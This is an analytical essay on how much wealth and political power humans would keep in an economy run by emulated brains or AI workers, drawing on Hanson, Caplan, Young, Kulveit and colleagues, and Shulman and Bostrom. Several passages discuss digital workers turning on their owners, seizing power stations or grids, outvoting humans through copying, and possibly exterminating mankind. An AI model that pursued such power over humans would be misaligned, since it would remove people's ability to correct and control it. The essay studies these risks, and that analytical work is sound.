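# Political and economic power of humans in economies dominated by digital workers

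## What would an economy run by digital workers look like?

A digital worker is software that does a job a human could do. Most writing about digital workers is about which jobs they will take and how soon. Fewer writers suppose that software does nearly all the work and ask how much wealth and political power humans would still have. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote a book about one such economy in 2016. The economist Bryan Caplan attacked it the month it came out, and the two argued in public about, among other things, whether humans in Hanson's future would have much to complain about. Writers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026, mostly considering AI systems rather than the copied human brains Hanson had written about.

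### Ems and AI workers

An em (short for "emulation") is a computer model of one particular human brain, close enough to the original that it behaves as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of making one into three parts. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice to trace which neuron connects to which. Then they build a computer model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes.

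That last condition separates an emulation from a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions quite well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

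Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. No method can yet record single spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that emulation is three to eight years away for a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish and a few decades away for a human.

Developers train an AI worker on large amounts of text and other data until it can do useful tasks. It is not a copy of any person, and however well it imitates people, it does not process information the way a brain does. An em would have the loyalties, ambitions and fears of the known person it was copied from. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that engineers would still understand brains too poorly to make more than small changes to these motives, so an employer who wanted to know what an em cares about could start from what the original cared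 about. Caplan, reviewing the book on the economics site Econlib, thought employers would copy mostly humble workaholics, which would make ems much more like obedient robots than Hanson allows. An AI system's motives, if it has any, depend on its training, so an employer could not infer them from those of a human original.

The law may also come to treat ems differently from other AI systems. Legal personhood for AI systems is so far only a proposal, and some American states have ruled it out in advance. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, recounts that Idaho was the first, with a 2022 statute under which artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced similar bills and four where the bills have passed. *Ohio House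 Bill 469* would bar an AI system from owning property and give its assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. No em exists yet, so no court has ruled on one. Hanson classes ems as a form of AI, so a judge might read Idaho's wording to cover them, but an em who remembers having been a citizen could cite that past in arguing for personhood, which a chatbot could not do.

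Ems and AI workers are both software, so anyone with the file and a spare machine can make another. Raising and educating a human worker takes around twenty years, but a new em starts with all the memories and skills of the em it was copied from, and the two diverge from then on. An employer could train one em as a tax lawyer and have a million tax lawyers for the price of the computers. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca starts from the point that owners can create AI entities at almost no cost. Zucca adds that many of them run on one underlying model, so a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once.

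Employers could also pay for faster workers. Hanson estimates that an em's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would need about 1,000 times the hardware and would get through about two years and nine months of experience in one calendar day. If cost does scale this way, faster ems would finish work sooner, but their labour would be no cheaper per hour of thought.

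### Hanson's scenario

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then uses standard economics, with a fair amount of physics and sociology, to work out everything else.

In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says most ems (emulations of scanned human brains) would be copies of the best few hundred humans, because an employer who can have any number of copies of the best candidate has little use for the second best. The first scans would destroy the brain, and the first people to undergo them would be at the peak of their careers. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan. A typical copy would split off to do a task, work for a few hours, and then end or retire.

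Employers keep adding copies of ems as long as another copy earns more than its hardware costs. This competition drives wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Humans can't live on wages that low, so all of them have to retire.

In Hanson's scenario, ems crowd into a few very dense cities, partly because of signal delay. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so two ems who want to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other. The cities are also hot, and cooling pipes take up roughly half their volume. Humans have the rest of the Earth to live on, at least for a while.

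Output then doubles about once a month. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, compares this with today's world economy, which doubles about every 15 years. Monthly doubling means growth by a factor of about 4,000 in one year and about 17 million in two. Hanson expects such fast growth mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, so labour no longer limits growth. He estimates the pace in two ways. The first uses the time that manufacturing equipment would need to reproduce itself. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. The second uses past jumps in growth rates. The farming economy grew much faster than the foraging one, and the industrial economy much faster than the farming one. Another jump of similar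 size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

Caplan rejects this outright. He points to bottlenecks from zoning and other regulation, natural resources, and any crucial task that ems do badly and humans would have to do at human speed. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming and before industry. In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan answered that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, and he put its probability at one in a million at most, even if ems arrive.

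Neither side has much evidence. Two earlier jumps are a tiny sample (Hanson calls them "only a weak clue"), and a printer that copies itself is little evidence about mines, power stations and planning permission. Caplan's one in a million expresses how absurd he finds the claim and isn't based on a calculation. Much of the scenario doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows. If ems are cheaper than people, people lose their wages whether output doubles in a month or in ten years. The comfortable retirement does depend on fast growth, since even a small saver would get rich if investments doubled anywhere near once a month, but not if they doubled every 15 years.

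Humans would fund that retirement from what they own when the era begins, which is everything, including land, shares, bonds and patents. Hanson expects humans' share of all wealth to fall while the total amount they own rises fast. He hopes ems will leave human property alone, much as workers today mostly do with pensioners' property. He advises people to acquire other assets before the era begins so that they don't depend on wages.

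The era may last only a year or two in human time, which is one or two thousand years for an em running at the typical speed. Hanson told MIT IDE that something else then follows, "I know not what". A human who retires at the start could easily live another forty years, so even if Hanson is right about everything he describes, nearly all of that retirement would fall in a period he claims to know very little about.

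### The same question with AI systems

Hanson wrote about ems because he expected them first. In September 2016 he said on Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* that emulation might plausibly arrive within the next century, and that ordinary AI, at its past rate of progress, would need two to four centuries to reach human level in all areas. That order now looks wrong, because companies already use AI systems for paid office work and human emulation is still decades off. An economy of digital workers is therefore more likely to emerge as AI systems replace human labour bit by bit, over years or decades.

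*Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his account of where such an economy could end up. Bostrom assumes cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid adoption, little regulation and well-protected property. In this scenario, human wages fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Capital, which here includes the AI systems, earns all the income. People who own capital become very wealthy, and people who own none depend on charity or redistribution.

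By late 2026 the shift to digital workers had not gone far. About 6 per cent of American working hours involved help from AI, according to a JP Morgan report described in Rai's *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk*. International Business Times' *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027* reports that the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor found little sign of AI eliminating jobs on a large scale, but it also notes fewer openings for junior staff. Employers in a World Economic Forum survey expected AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million by 2032, according to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026).

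### Who gets the income

Capital means productive assets, such as land, machines, data centres and software, together with the financial claims on them, such as shares. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to humans for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital.

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profit, rent and interest. Its labour share is 60 per cent and its capital share is 40 per cent. AI systems then take over most of the jobs, total income rises to 1,000, and human wages fall to 20. The labour share is now 2 per cent and the capital share 98 per cent. The country is ten times richer, but wage earners as a group have lost two-thirds of their income. A family that owned a hundredth of the capital, and kept that share, has seen its income from capital rise from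 0.4 to 9.8.

The accounts look different with ems, because ems may draw wages. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income. Suppose ems earn 600 of the 1,000 and humans earn nothing from work, so the human labour share is zero. The owners of capital then get 400, which is still ten times what they had before. If the law treated ems as property, their owners would get the 600 as well. The legal standing of digital workers therefore determines who receives more than half of the income in this example.

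### Numbers, work, ownership and control

People who worry about humans in such an economy may be concerned about any of four things. The first is how many humans there are compared with digital workers. The second is how much of the work humans still do. The third is what fraction of the capital they own. The fourth is control, the ability to decide what an organisation or a society does and to reverse decisions that others have made. These four measures do not necessarily rise and fall together.

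Working for a company, owning it and controlling it don't have to go together. A retired bus driver who owns shares in a car company with 100,000 employees does none of its work, and the people who do outnumber her 100,000 to one. With two hundred shares she has no noticeable say in the company, but with 60 per cent of the shares she can replace the board. Meanwhile, the chief executive may own almost none of the company and still decide most of what it does from day to day.

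Caplan and Hanson both used shareholders to make their case, but they had different kinds in mind. Caplan asked whether it makes sense to feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't personally assemble cars. Hanson, in a comment under Caplan's review, asked how much "control" stockholders have over public companies today. His question is fair for someone who owns two hundred shares but weaker for someone who owns 60 per cent of the company.

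In Hanson's scenario, humans are vastly outnumbered and do almost no paid work. They start out owning everything, but their share then shrinks. Hanson is much less definite about how much control they have. He calls them marginal to the em world, while Caplan calls the same humans "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".

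## When would humans count as marginalised?

The economists Hanson and Caplan agree that humans in the em scenario would be a rich minority with almost no work to do. They disagree about whether to call such people marginalised, but part of that disagreement is only about what the word means.

### The 2016 exchange

Hanson uses the word in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted in his June 2016 review on Econlib. He writes that our industrial world marginalises foragers and subsistence farmers, and that humans, whom the book mostly ignores, are likewise "not the main inhabitants of the em era".

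Caplan called this a bizarre definition. He imagined foragers and subsistence farmers owning 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets, housing and so on. They might never run a company or sit on a board, but nobody would call them marginalised, because they would be fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge". Caplan thought the same seemed true of humans in Hanson's scenario, since Hanson had made little effort to show otherwise.

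Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He classed six of Caplan's ten criticisms, including this one, as mainly about language. He wrote that many people at his talks had complained about humans "no longer being at the center of action", even when they understood that humans could for a while own most of the em world and so direct how it spends its spare resources. He had used their words to acknowledge their concern.

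In a second post on Econlib, Caplan called such concerns silly, at least in Hanson's scenario, and pointed out that General Motors shareholders don't assemble cars. He also objected to Hanson's remark that "very little happens" to humans during the em era, arguing that they would become rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and how their politics, religion and competition for status would change.

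Hanson calls a group marginalised when it is not central to what is going on. His phrase "main inhabitants" suggests counting people, while "center of action" suggests judging whose activities matter. A general is central to a war in the second sense, even though his soldiers outnumber him. Humans in the em scenario are marginalised in both senses, so Hanson never had to choose between them. His definition is a good guide to what a visitor to the em era would notice, and it explains why a book about that era is mostly about ems. It doesn't cover whether marginalised people are badly off, or whether they could stop what is happening at the centre. For example, the owner of an office tower who visits only once a year can still decline to renew the lease.

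Caplan never defines "marginalised", but his forager example implies that a marginalised group is one without wealth and final authority. The foragers in the example have both, and their authority comes from their wealth. If they kept their 90 per cent but trustees they could not dismiss voted their shares and set their allowances, they would be just as rich, but it would be much less obvious that "marginalised" is the wrong word for them. Authority therefore seems to matter more to Caplan's verdict than wealth does, and he assumes that owners have it. Hanson's question about how little stockholders control challenges that assumption.

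Caplan's definition is useful for deciding whether to sympathise with someone, which was his point about General Motors. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover any of the problems that a person with both wealth and power might have.

### Tractors and Mark Zuckerberg

Hanson and Caplan had the same argument over the word "dominate". In another passage of his book, Hanson says that the book breaks a taboo by imagining robots "dominating the world", sidelining ordinary humans and ending their ability to earn wages. Caplan replied in his review that robots would dominate humans no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders.

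Hanson and Caplan debated this publicly on 17 October at the Soho Forum (2016), a debate series in New York. The resolution was close to the book's wording: "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." Hanson argued for it and Caplan against.

According to Caplan (Econlib, 2016), the debate depended partly on the dictionary definition of "dominate". Merriam-Webster lists three senses: to have control or power over something, to be the most important part of it, and to be much more powerful or successful than others in a contest. Hanson relied on something like "most important part". When challenged, he accepted that tractors already dominate agriculture, and he denied that Zuckerberg dominates Facebook.

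Caplan found both answers odd, but they are consistent. Tractors are arguably the most important part of a modern farm yet control nothing, while a chief executive can control a company and do very little of its work. If ems dominate the world only as tractors dominate farming, humans could still own it and give the orders. In this sense of "dominate", the resolution is much less alarming than it sounds, so Caplan had some reason to complain that Hanson was retreating from his own thesis.

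Caplan had also shifted. In June he wrote that robots would not dominate humans in Hanson's scenario in any ordinary sense, but in October he wrote that they dominate by all three definitions. He changed his answer because Hanson had admitted to a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented underneath that he had meant at most 30 per cent. A postscript to the June review helps to reconcile the two claims. Caplan thought people would be pleased to live in the em era as Hanson describes it, but horrified by the era that would really follow from Hanson's assumptions. His June claim was about the era Hanson describes, and by October he was judging the one he expected to follow.

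### Comfortable people whom nobody needs

Political philosophy suggests an answer to Caplan's question about how happy the new leisure class would be. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a reprint of work from 1990, Iris Marion Young (2014) defines marginals as "people the system of labor cannot or will not use". She was writing about the late twentieth-century United States, not about robots. Her examples include old people, workers who lose their jobs and can't find new ones, many single mothers, many disabled people, and American Indians, especially those on reservations.

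Young calls marginalisation perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression, because a society that has no use for a whole category of people may let them sink into severe poverty or even exterminate them. She also describes two harms that money alone doesn't cure. People who depend on welfare have to put up with officials who make rules for them, pry into their lives and claim to know what is good for them. People outside the system of work lose the chance to use their abilities in ways their society recognises.

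Only some of this carries over to the em scenario. Retirees who live on their own investments are not poor and don't answer to a welfare office, though humans who entered the era owning nothing might well have to answer to one. The loss of recognised work would affect nearly everyone. Young writes that even if marginal people had comfortable lives, within institutions that respected their freedom and dignity, they would still suffer from "uselessness, boredom, and lack of self-respect". Her example is old people who have enough to live comfortably but whom she still considers oppressed.

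Her definition shows a weakness in the General Motors comparison. A shareholder who doesn't assemble cars may work as a dentist, or could take a job if she wanted one. A human in the em era would have no such choice. Caplan doesn't deny this. In a short later assessment, Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he writes that the humans "no longer contribute anything to the global economy" and calls them true rentiers, meaning people who live entirely off their property, but he doesn't consider this a reason to pity them.

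He may be right about many of them. Plenty of people look forward to retirement and enjoy it. Young asserts that comfortable marginal people are bored and lack self-respect, but she offers no measurements, and both presumably vary a good deal from person to person. Her claim could still hold, since she thinks that shutting people out of organised cooperation is unjust in itself. But then a contented retiree would count as the victim of an injustice that she doesn't feel.

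It is also unclear what would count as useful participation once most of the population is software. Humans in the em era could still teach one another's children, run hospitals for one another and hold office in human towns. Young suggests organising some productive activity outside the wage system, through public works or self-employed collectives, so she doesn't think recognition requires a wage. People could escape marginalisation without earning anything if recognition from other humans is enough, but probably not if it has to come from the wider society, which by then consists mostly of ems. Young didn't need to decide whose recognition counts, because she was writing about human societies.

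Young treats marginalisation and powerlessness as two of five forms of oppression, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains that any one of the five is enough to make a group oppressed. Powerless people must take orders and rarely get to give them. A third form is exploitation, in which one group's work steadily benefits another group. A retired human with a large block of voting shares would be marginalised but not powerless. The ems whose work pays the shareholder's dividends would have jobs, but by Young's account they would be exploited. Marginalisation in Young's sense is therefore a harm that wealth doesn't remove, and humans could be marginalised whether or not they held power.

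### Losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI systems slowly replacing people throughout society, focuses mainly on control. It defines humans as "disempowered" when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper distinguishes a milder, relative form of disempowerment from a severe, absolute one, and describes each in the economy, culture and government.

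Relative disempowerment in the economy means that people stay well off but lose influence compared with AI systems. They might live on capital, government payments or a basic income, and their purchasing power might even grow, while AI systems command more of the resources and make more of the decisions. Suppose human spending doubles in real terms from 50 to 100 while the whole economy grows from 50 to 5,000. People now account for 2 per cent of demand, and firms have far more reason to build for whoever spends the other 98 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues think that nearly all economic activity might end up serving the AI systems' own operations. They would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell.

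In the relative form of marginalisation, governments still hold elections, but citizens' votes make less and less difference. Politicians still appear to decide, but they rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans depend on. In government, it means the state treats its citizens as threats or inconveniences to be managed, under laws they can't understand.

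The line between the two forms is not entirely clear. One of the paper's examples of absolute disempowerment is cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. If well-fed humans with no say at all would also count as absolutely disempowered, then unmet needs can't define the absolute form. It still seems best to keep "absolute" for people who can no longer secure the basics, since that is how the paper introduces the term, though someone can lose all influence long before going hungry.

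Young observes that most people in advanced capitalist countries don't regularly take part in decisions that affect their lives. If having little influence were enough to count as disempowered, most individuals would be disempowered already. Kulveit and colleagues' definition makes more sense for humanity as a whole, or as a description of change over time, which is mostly how they use it.

A falling share of influence isn't always a loss of control. Someone whose stake in a company drops from 100 to 60 per cent loses a good deal of relative influence but can still replace the board. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter test for what they call permanent human disempowerment. People keep meaningful agency as long as they can use suitable institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI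 operates. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose this ability and every realistic means of regaining it, so handing decisions to machines or depending on them doesn't qualify by itself.

By this test, people could be numerous and prosperous, keep all their formal authority, and still be disempowered, which makes the test hard to apply. Sienicki and Sienicki represent agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they say the scale is not calibrated, and it doesn't show how influence is spread among people. A world in which ten humans command every machine and the rest command none might score quite well. Definitions based on influence can catch a slow loss that rising incomes would hide, but they don't help decide whether a retiree with plenty of influence and nothing to do is marginalised.

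### The definitions applied to five groups

The table applies each definition to the same five groups. A few of the verdicts come from the writers themselves. Hanson gives foragers as an example, Young names old people and American Indians, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and some are debatable. "Shareholders" here means people who together own most of a large company, as in Caplan's example.

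| Group | Not central to events (Hanson) | Without wealth and final authority (Caplan) | Shut out of useful participation (Young) | Losing influence (Kulveit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day foragers | Yes | Yes | Yes in the industrial economy, no among themselves | Relative: yes. Absolute: where they lose the land that feeds them |
| Shareholders | Yes inside the company, no outside it | No | No, they can work elsewhere | No |
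| Pensioners with adequate savings | Mostly yes | Not without wealth, but they share authority with other voters | Yes | No, while their votes and savings count |
| Indigenous peoples in North America | Yes | Mostly yes, despite some self-government | Yes for many, especially on reservations | Relative: yes, at least in culture |
| Humans in the em scenario | Yes | No, if owning most of the capital puts them in charge | Yes, unless activity among humans counts | Relative: yes, as their share of wealth falls. Absolute: no, while ems respect their property |

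Hanson counts both foragers and humans in the em scenario as marginalised because others vastly outnumber them. Caplan distinguishes the two groups by what they own. His thought experiment changes the foragers' property but not their numbers or work, so anyone who changes their mind about the foragers as a result is judging by ownership, or by the control that is supposed to come with it.

In terms of work, pensioners are the closest match to humans in the em scenario, which is why Young's definition covers both. They are a poorer match on ownership, because pensioners today hold only some of the wealth, while humans would start the em era with all of it. Pensioners also show that Caplan's definition is incomplete. As a group they have savings but no final authority, and he doesn't say whether lacking one of the two is enough to make a group marginalised.

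The shareholders, the group Caplan chose for his comparison, fare best. They do no work in one company but can work anywhere else, whereas humans in the em scenario would do no work anywhere in the economy. A definition based on ownership and control leaves out this difference because it concerns work.

Nearly all the definitions lead to the same verdict on the Indigenous peoples of North America, so their case is little help in choosing a definition. But it does show that a community can flourish by its own past standards while the society around it grows so much faster that its influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many of these cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever. Artists have better tools, digital media spread traditional knowledge more widely, and tribes have stronger ties with one another. Yet these cultures have little influence within the states around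 them. People in a booming em economy could easily mistake their own flourishing for evidence that their influence isn't shrinking.

Nobody knows what the humans in the em scenario could do with their ownership, so it is unclear whether they would lack final authority and how much influence they would lose. These are the only verdicts that depend on an unknown fact.

### Would they really be in charge?

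The dispute between Hanson and Caplan is partly verbal. They could agree that humans would be outnumbered, idle, rich and able to overrule the ems whenever they liked, and expect the same things to happen, yet Hanson could still call humans marginalised while Caplan refused to. Hanson treated that part of the dispute as verbal in a later post, Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, where he set aside Caplan's complaints about language and emphasis and listed three disagreements of substance: how fast an em economy would grow, how docile ems would be, and whether they would be slaves.

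That list leaves out whether humans could overrule the ems, though the ems' docility directly affects this. Hanson had already put two limits on human authority in his first reply. Humans would own most of the em world "for a while", and they would direct its "spare" resources. The second limit could be severe because, as Hanson explained in a comment under Caplan's review on Econlib, ems live in a subsistence economy, where most output goes on the minimum needed to keep everyone running, such as computers, energy and cooling. If upkeep took 90 of every 100 units of output, human owners would have at most 10 to direct as they pleased. They could be very rich on that and still have little say over what most of the economy did.

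In the Bet On It assessment, Caplan argues that humans will stay in charge of politics and business as long as digital workers are psychologically like robots. If they are psychologically like people, he expects that they will probably do terrible things to the first generation of humans who meet them. Within a few of their own generations, which pass very quickly in human time, these workers would develop a separate identity and social ties, and Caplan thinks this would create the conditions for conflict and possibly genocide.

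Caplan expects ems (emulated human brains) to be robot-like. As Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias, Caplan argues that humans would at first control which brains were copied and how the copies woke up. He says most people, and therefore most legal systems, wouldn't regard ems as human, so nothing would stop a self-interested employer from picking docile people to copy and enslaving the copies. Hanson replies that, since the first scans would be fatal, either the first people scanned would expect decent treatment as ems, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. He adds that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers aren't especially productive today.

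Caplan's counterexample, in his second Econlib post, is the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's top scientists worked under threat of death, could not flee, and built the bomb quickly. This single case shows that fear can get difficult, creative work out of people. It gives less support to Caplan's claim that humans would stay in charge, because Stalin had police and prison camps to back up his threats. Retired humans would need others to enforce theirs, and in an economy where ems do nearly all the work, the guards would be ems too.

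Hanson and Caplan also roughly tested how much docility matters. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book for errors, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson went through Caplan's specific objections and counted 63 per cent, half of which he attributed to Caplan's assumption that ems are literally robot-like. On that assumption, ems never disagree with one another, never need to make excuses, and form groups only when ordered to. This is hard to reconcile with ems being copies of people. A careful employer could choose unusually obedient people to copy, but would struggle to find a person who never disagrees with anyone, and the copy of an ordinary obedient person would still be a person with some wishes of its own.

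Caplan thinks human-like ems would probably turn on their owners. The ems in Hanson's book are human-like, so by Caplan's reasoning the humans living among them would probably be "ultimately in charge" only for a short time, and would then end up a good deal worse off than marginalised. Human-like ems don't have to lead to disaster, since employers today stay in charge of ambitious staff who want their bosses' jobs, but Caplan can't easily use this argument given what he expects ems to do.

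## What follows if humans are outnumbered?

Hanson and Caplan both assumed that ems would vastly outnumber humans. They would by most counting methods, but the totals vary enormously between methods, and a large total doesn't show what the ems could do with their numbers.

### Counting digital workers

A census of humans works because each body has one mind, and these minds all run at about the same speed and usually last for decades. None of this has to be true of digital workers. On Hanson's estimate of hardware costs, a machine that can run one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed. Its owner could also delete each of those 1,000 after an hour and start a fresh copy in its place.

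| Use of the machine for one day | Minds at any moment | Minds over the day | New experience per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One em at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1 | About 2 years 9 months |
| Ems at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 | One day |
| Ems at human speed, replaced every hour | 1,000 | 24,000 | One hour |

An owner can get 1,000 days of thought for about the same money from one mind running throughout or from 24,000 minds, each replaced after an hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that economic pressure could push owners toward frequent replacement, since a copy of the newest edition can take over a deleted mind's hardware immediately. They also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, the 24,000 copies count as one worker, at least until they diverge.

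The number of workers also doesn't determine what they can do. The fast em could finish a long proof in a day even if every step depended on the one before. The thousand slower ems couldn't finish it that quickly however they divided the work, but they could answer a thousand telephones at once.

AI workers are hard to count, because one trained model can run in many sessions at the same time, and a session can start helpers that last a few seconds. Their output is easier to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a 2026 scenario from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000. That is about 1,000 workers' worth of output per employee. This projection is equally consistent with 1,000 agents per employee or ten that each do the work of 100 people.

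Total hours of thought would be a steadier measure than headcount for most purposes. It wouldn't do for elections, which count heads.

### Buying an election

Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal political rights and were an enormous majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over benefits and the system of property rights. The majority could then vote to take away the wealth that was supposed to keep humans in charge.

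The majority might act for whoever paid to create it rather than for itself. Suppose a candidate is 500,000 votes behind, each copy of an em gets a vote, and running an em for a day costs $10. For a little over $5 million, she could make enough copies of her most loyal supporter to win, then delete them the next morning. A minimum voting age would barely delay her, because a copy of a 40-year-old remembers 40 years of life, and an em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 18 years in under a week.

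Making digital copies to gain votes only works if the law gives every copy a full vote and puts no limit on copying. The copies also have to vote as their creator expects, which is fairly likely on the first day but less likely after they have lived apart for years.

Numbers would matter in the same way for public benefits. If digital minds had the same claim to a basic income as humans, Shulman and Bostrom expect the budget to run out quickly, or the payment to fall below what a human needs to live. Giving more money to those who would benefit most, instead of paying everyone equally, wouldn't help humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

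*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* is mostly about moral claims, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it conflates two kinds. One mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or many minds with ordinary claims might collectively outweigh humans. Only the second kind would carry over to voting, since a single mind capable of a thousand times more happiness than a human would still have one vote.

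### Sharing votes and limiting copies

To find a remedy, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could duplicate themselves at will. They expect people would then change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most copies. One such change would require people to share their vote with any copies they make. A citizen with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would no longer increase anyone's influence.

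Vote-sharing would also keep ems in a permanent political minority. If most ems descend from a few hundred scanned people, billions of them would share a few hundred votes, even after centuries of experience had made them quite different people. Human children would each grow up to have a whole vote. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to AI workers, whose creator is usually a company with no vote to share.

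Shulman and Bostrom also suggest limits on copying, mainly to keep welfare systems solvent. A creator might have to post a bond large enough to support the new mind, or get a permit under a quota. With a bond of $1,000 per copy, the candidate above would need another $500 million, which some candidates could find. A low enough quota would stop her, but digital minds who already had a voting majority could raise the quota.

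Shulman and Bostrom's most ambitious proposal is to create a large majority of digital minds who live well, want to protect human rights and privileges, and design their successors to want the same. Humans wouldn't then have to enforce the arrangement themselves. One worry is that this manufactures consent, and Shulman and Bostrom compare it with parents who genetically engineer a child's loyalties. They answer that a programmer has to choose some set of preferences, since there is no natural default to leave alone, and that shaping them only lightly might avoid any inner conflict. This answer works better for AI systems than for ems, because an em does have a default in the character of the person scanned.

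### Objections to denying the vote

Lawmakers could instead give digital minds no vote at all. Shulman and Bostrom would test such a rule by asking whether people would accept it for non-digital minds in a similar position. They propose the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Vote-sharing can pass the test because it would also apply to humans who duplicated themselves. A ban on voting by software would probably fail, at least for ems, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans in this way would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

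A digital mind that has spent years as an administrator or a personal assistant may be more a part of the community than a human on the other side of the globe. That weakens the argument that digital minds should be banned from voting because people owe more to members of their own community than to strangers. A better defence of the ban is that moral status has never been enough for a vote. Children and foreign residents have full moral status, and most of them can't vote. Still, children can vote when they grow up and foreigners can usually vote somewhere, while a digital mind under a permanent ban could never vote anywhere.

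These objections are weaker for existing AI systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The article also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

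The whole discussion may also borrow too much from human politics. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a response to a later paper by Bostrom and Shulman, criticizes them for adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its basic concepts won't fit. For example, "one person, one vote" requires a way to tell where one person stops and the next begins, and there are at least three ways to draw that line for the machine in the table above.

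### Force and custom

Numbers help in a fight only if the larger side has weapons, can organise and wants to fight. To fight humans, a million digital tax lawyers in a data centre would need robots or control of the power stations and water systems that humans depend on. But in an economy where digital workers do nearly all the work, they would probably be running these already.

Organising might be easier for ems than for a human crowd. Copies of one person would have a good idea of how the others think, and ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have more than five years of planning time in a weekend. However, their owners could monitor them and switch them off, as long as whoever operated the controls was reliable. Armed minorities have often ruled much larger populations, so headcount alone does not decide who rules. It may matter even less with ems, because one fast em with the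 passwords to the electricity grid is more dangerous than a thousand slow ones without them.

Majorities also tend to set customs, such as which language people use and what behaviour they consider reasonable. A majority can only do this if it mixes with the minority and has different customs. Ems would start with the culture of the people scanned, and at typical em speeds they would find human conversation unbearably slow, so they might not mix much with humans. AI systems already talk to people all day, but a million copies of one model share a single set of habits. If those habits spread, the developer who trained the model has had more influence than the number of copies suggests.

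Digital minds could still gain formal power, because people who have worked alongside them for years and come to like them may be more willing to give them votes.

### Spending

A large group of consumers can change what an economy produces if its members have money. To have this influence, digital workers would need a legal right to be paid and to keep what they earn. They would also need to earn more than the subsistence wages Hanson expects, or they would have no real choice about what to buy.

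Suppose a million ems each earn $1,000 a year and need $980 of it for hardware and energy. Together they have $20 million left to spend as they like. A thousand humans with $100,000 each to spare have $100 million, five times as much, although ems outnumber them a thousand to one. The ems' $980 million of upkeep would still give firms a strong reason to build data centres and power stations, but the ems wouldn't be choosing this, because they would have to buy hardware and energy regardless of their preferences.

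If the law treats digital workers as property, their owners do the spending. Whether digital workers can own anything also affects how much of the world's capital humans can keep.

### What American law allows

Most state laws against AI personhood don't mention property. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) bans AI personhood but doesn't change the status of corporations and other bodies that the state already recognised.

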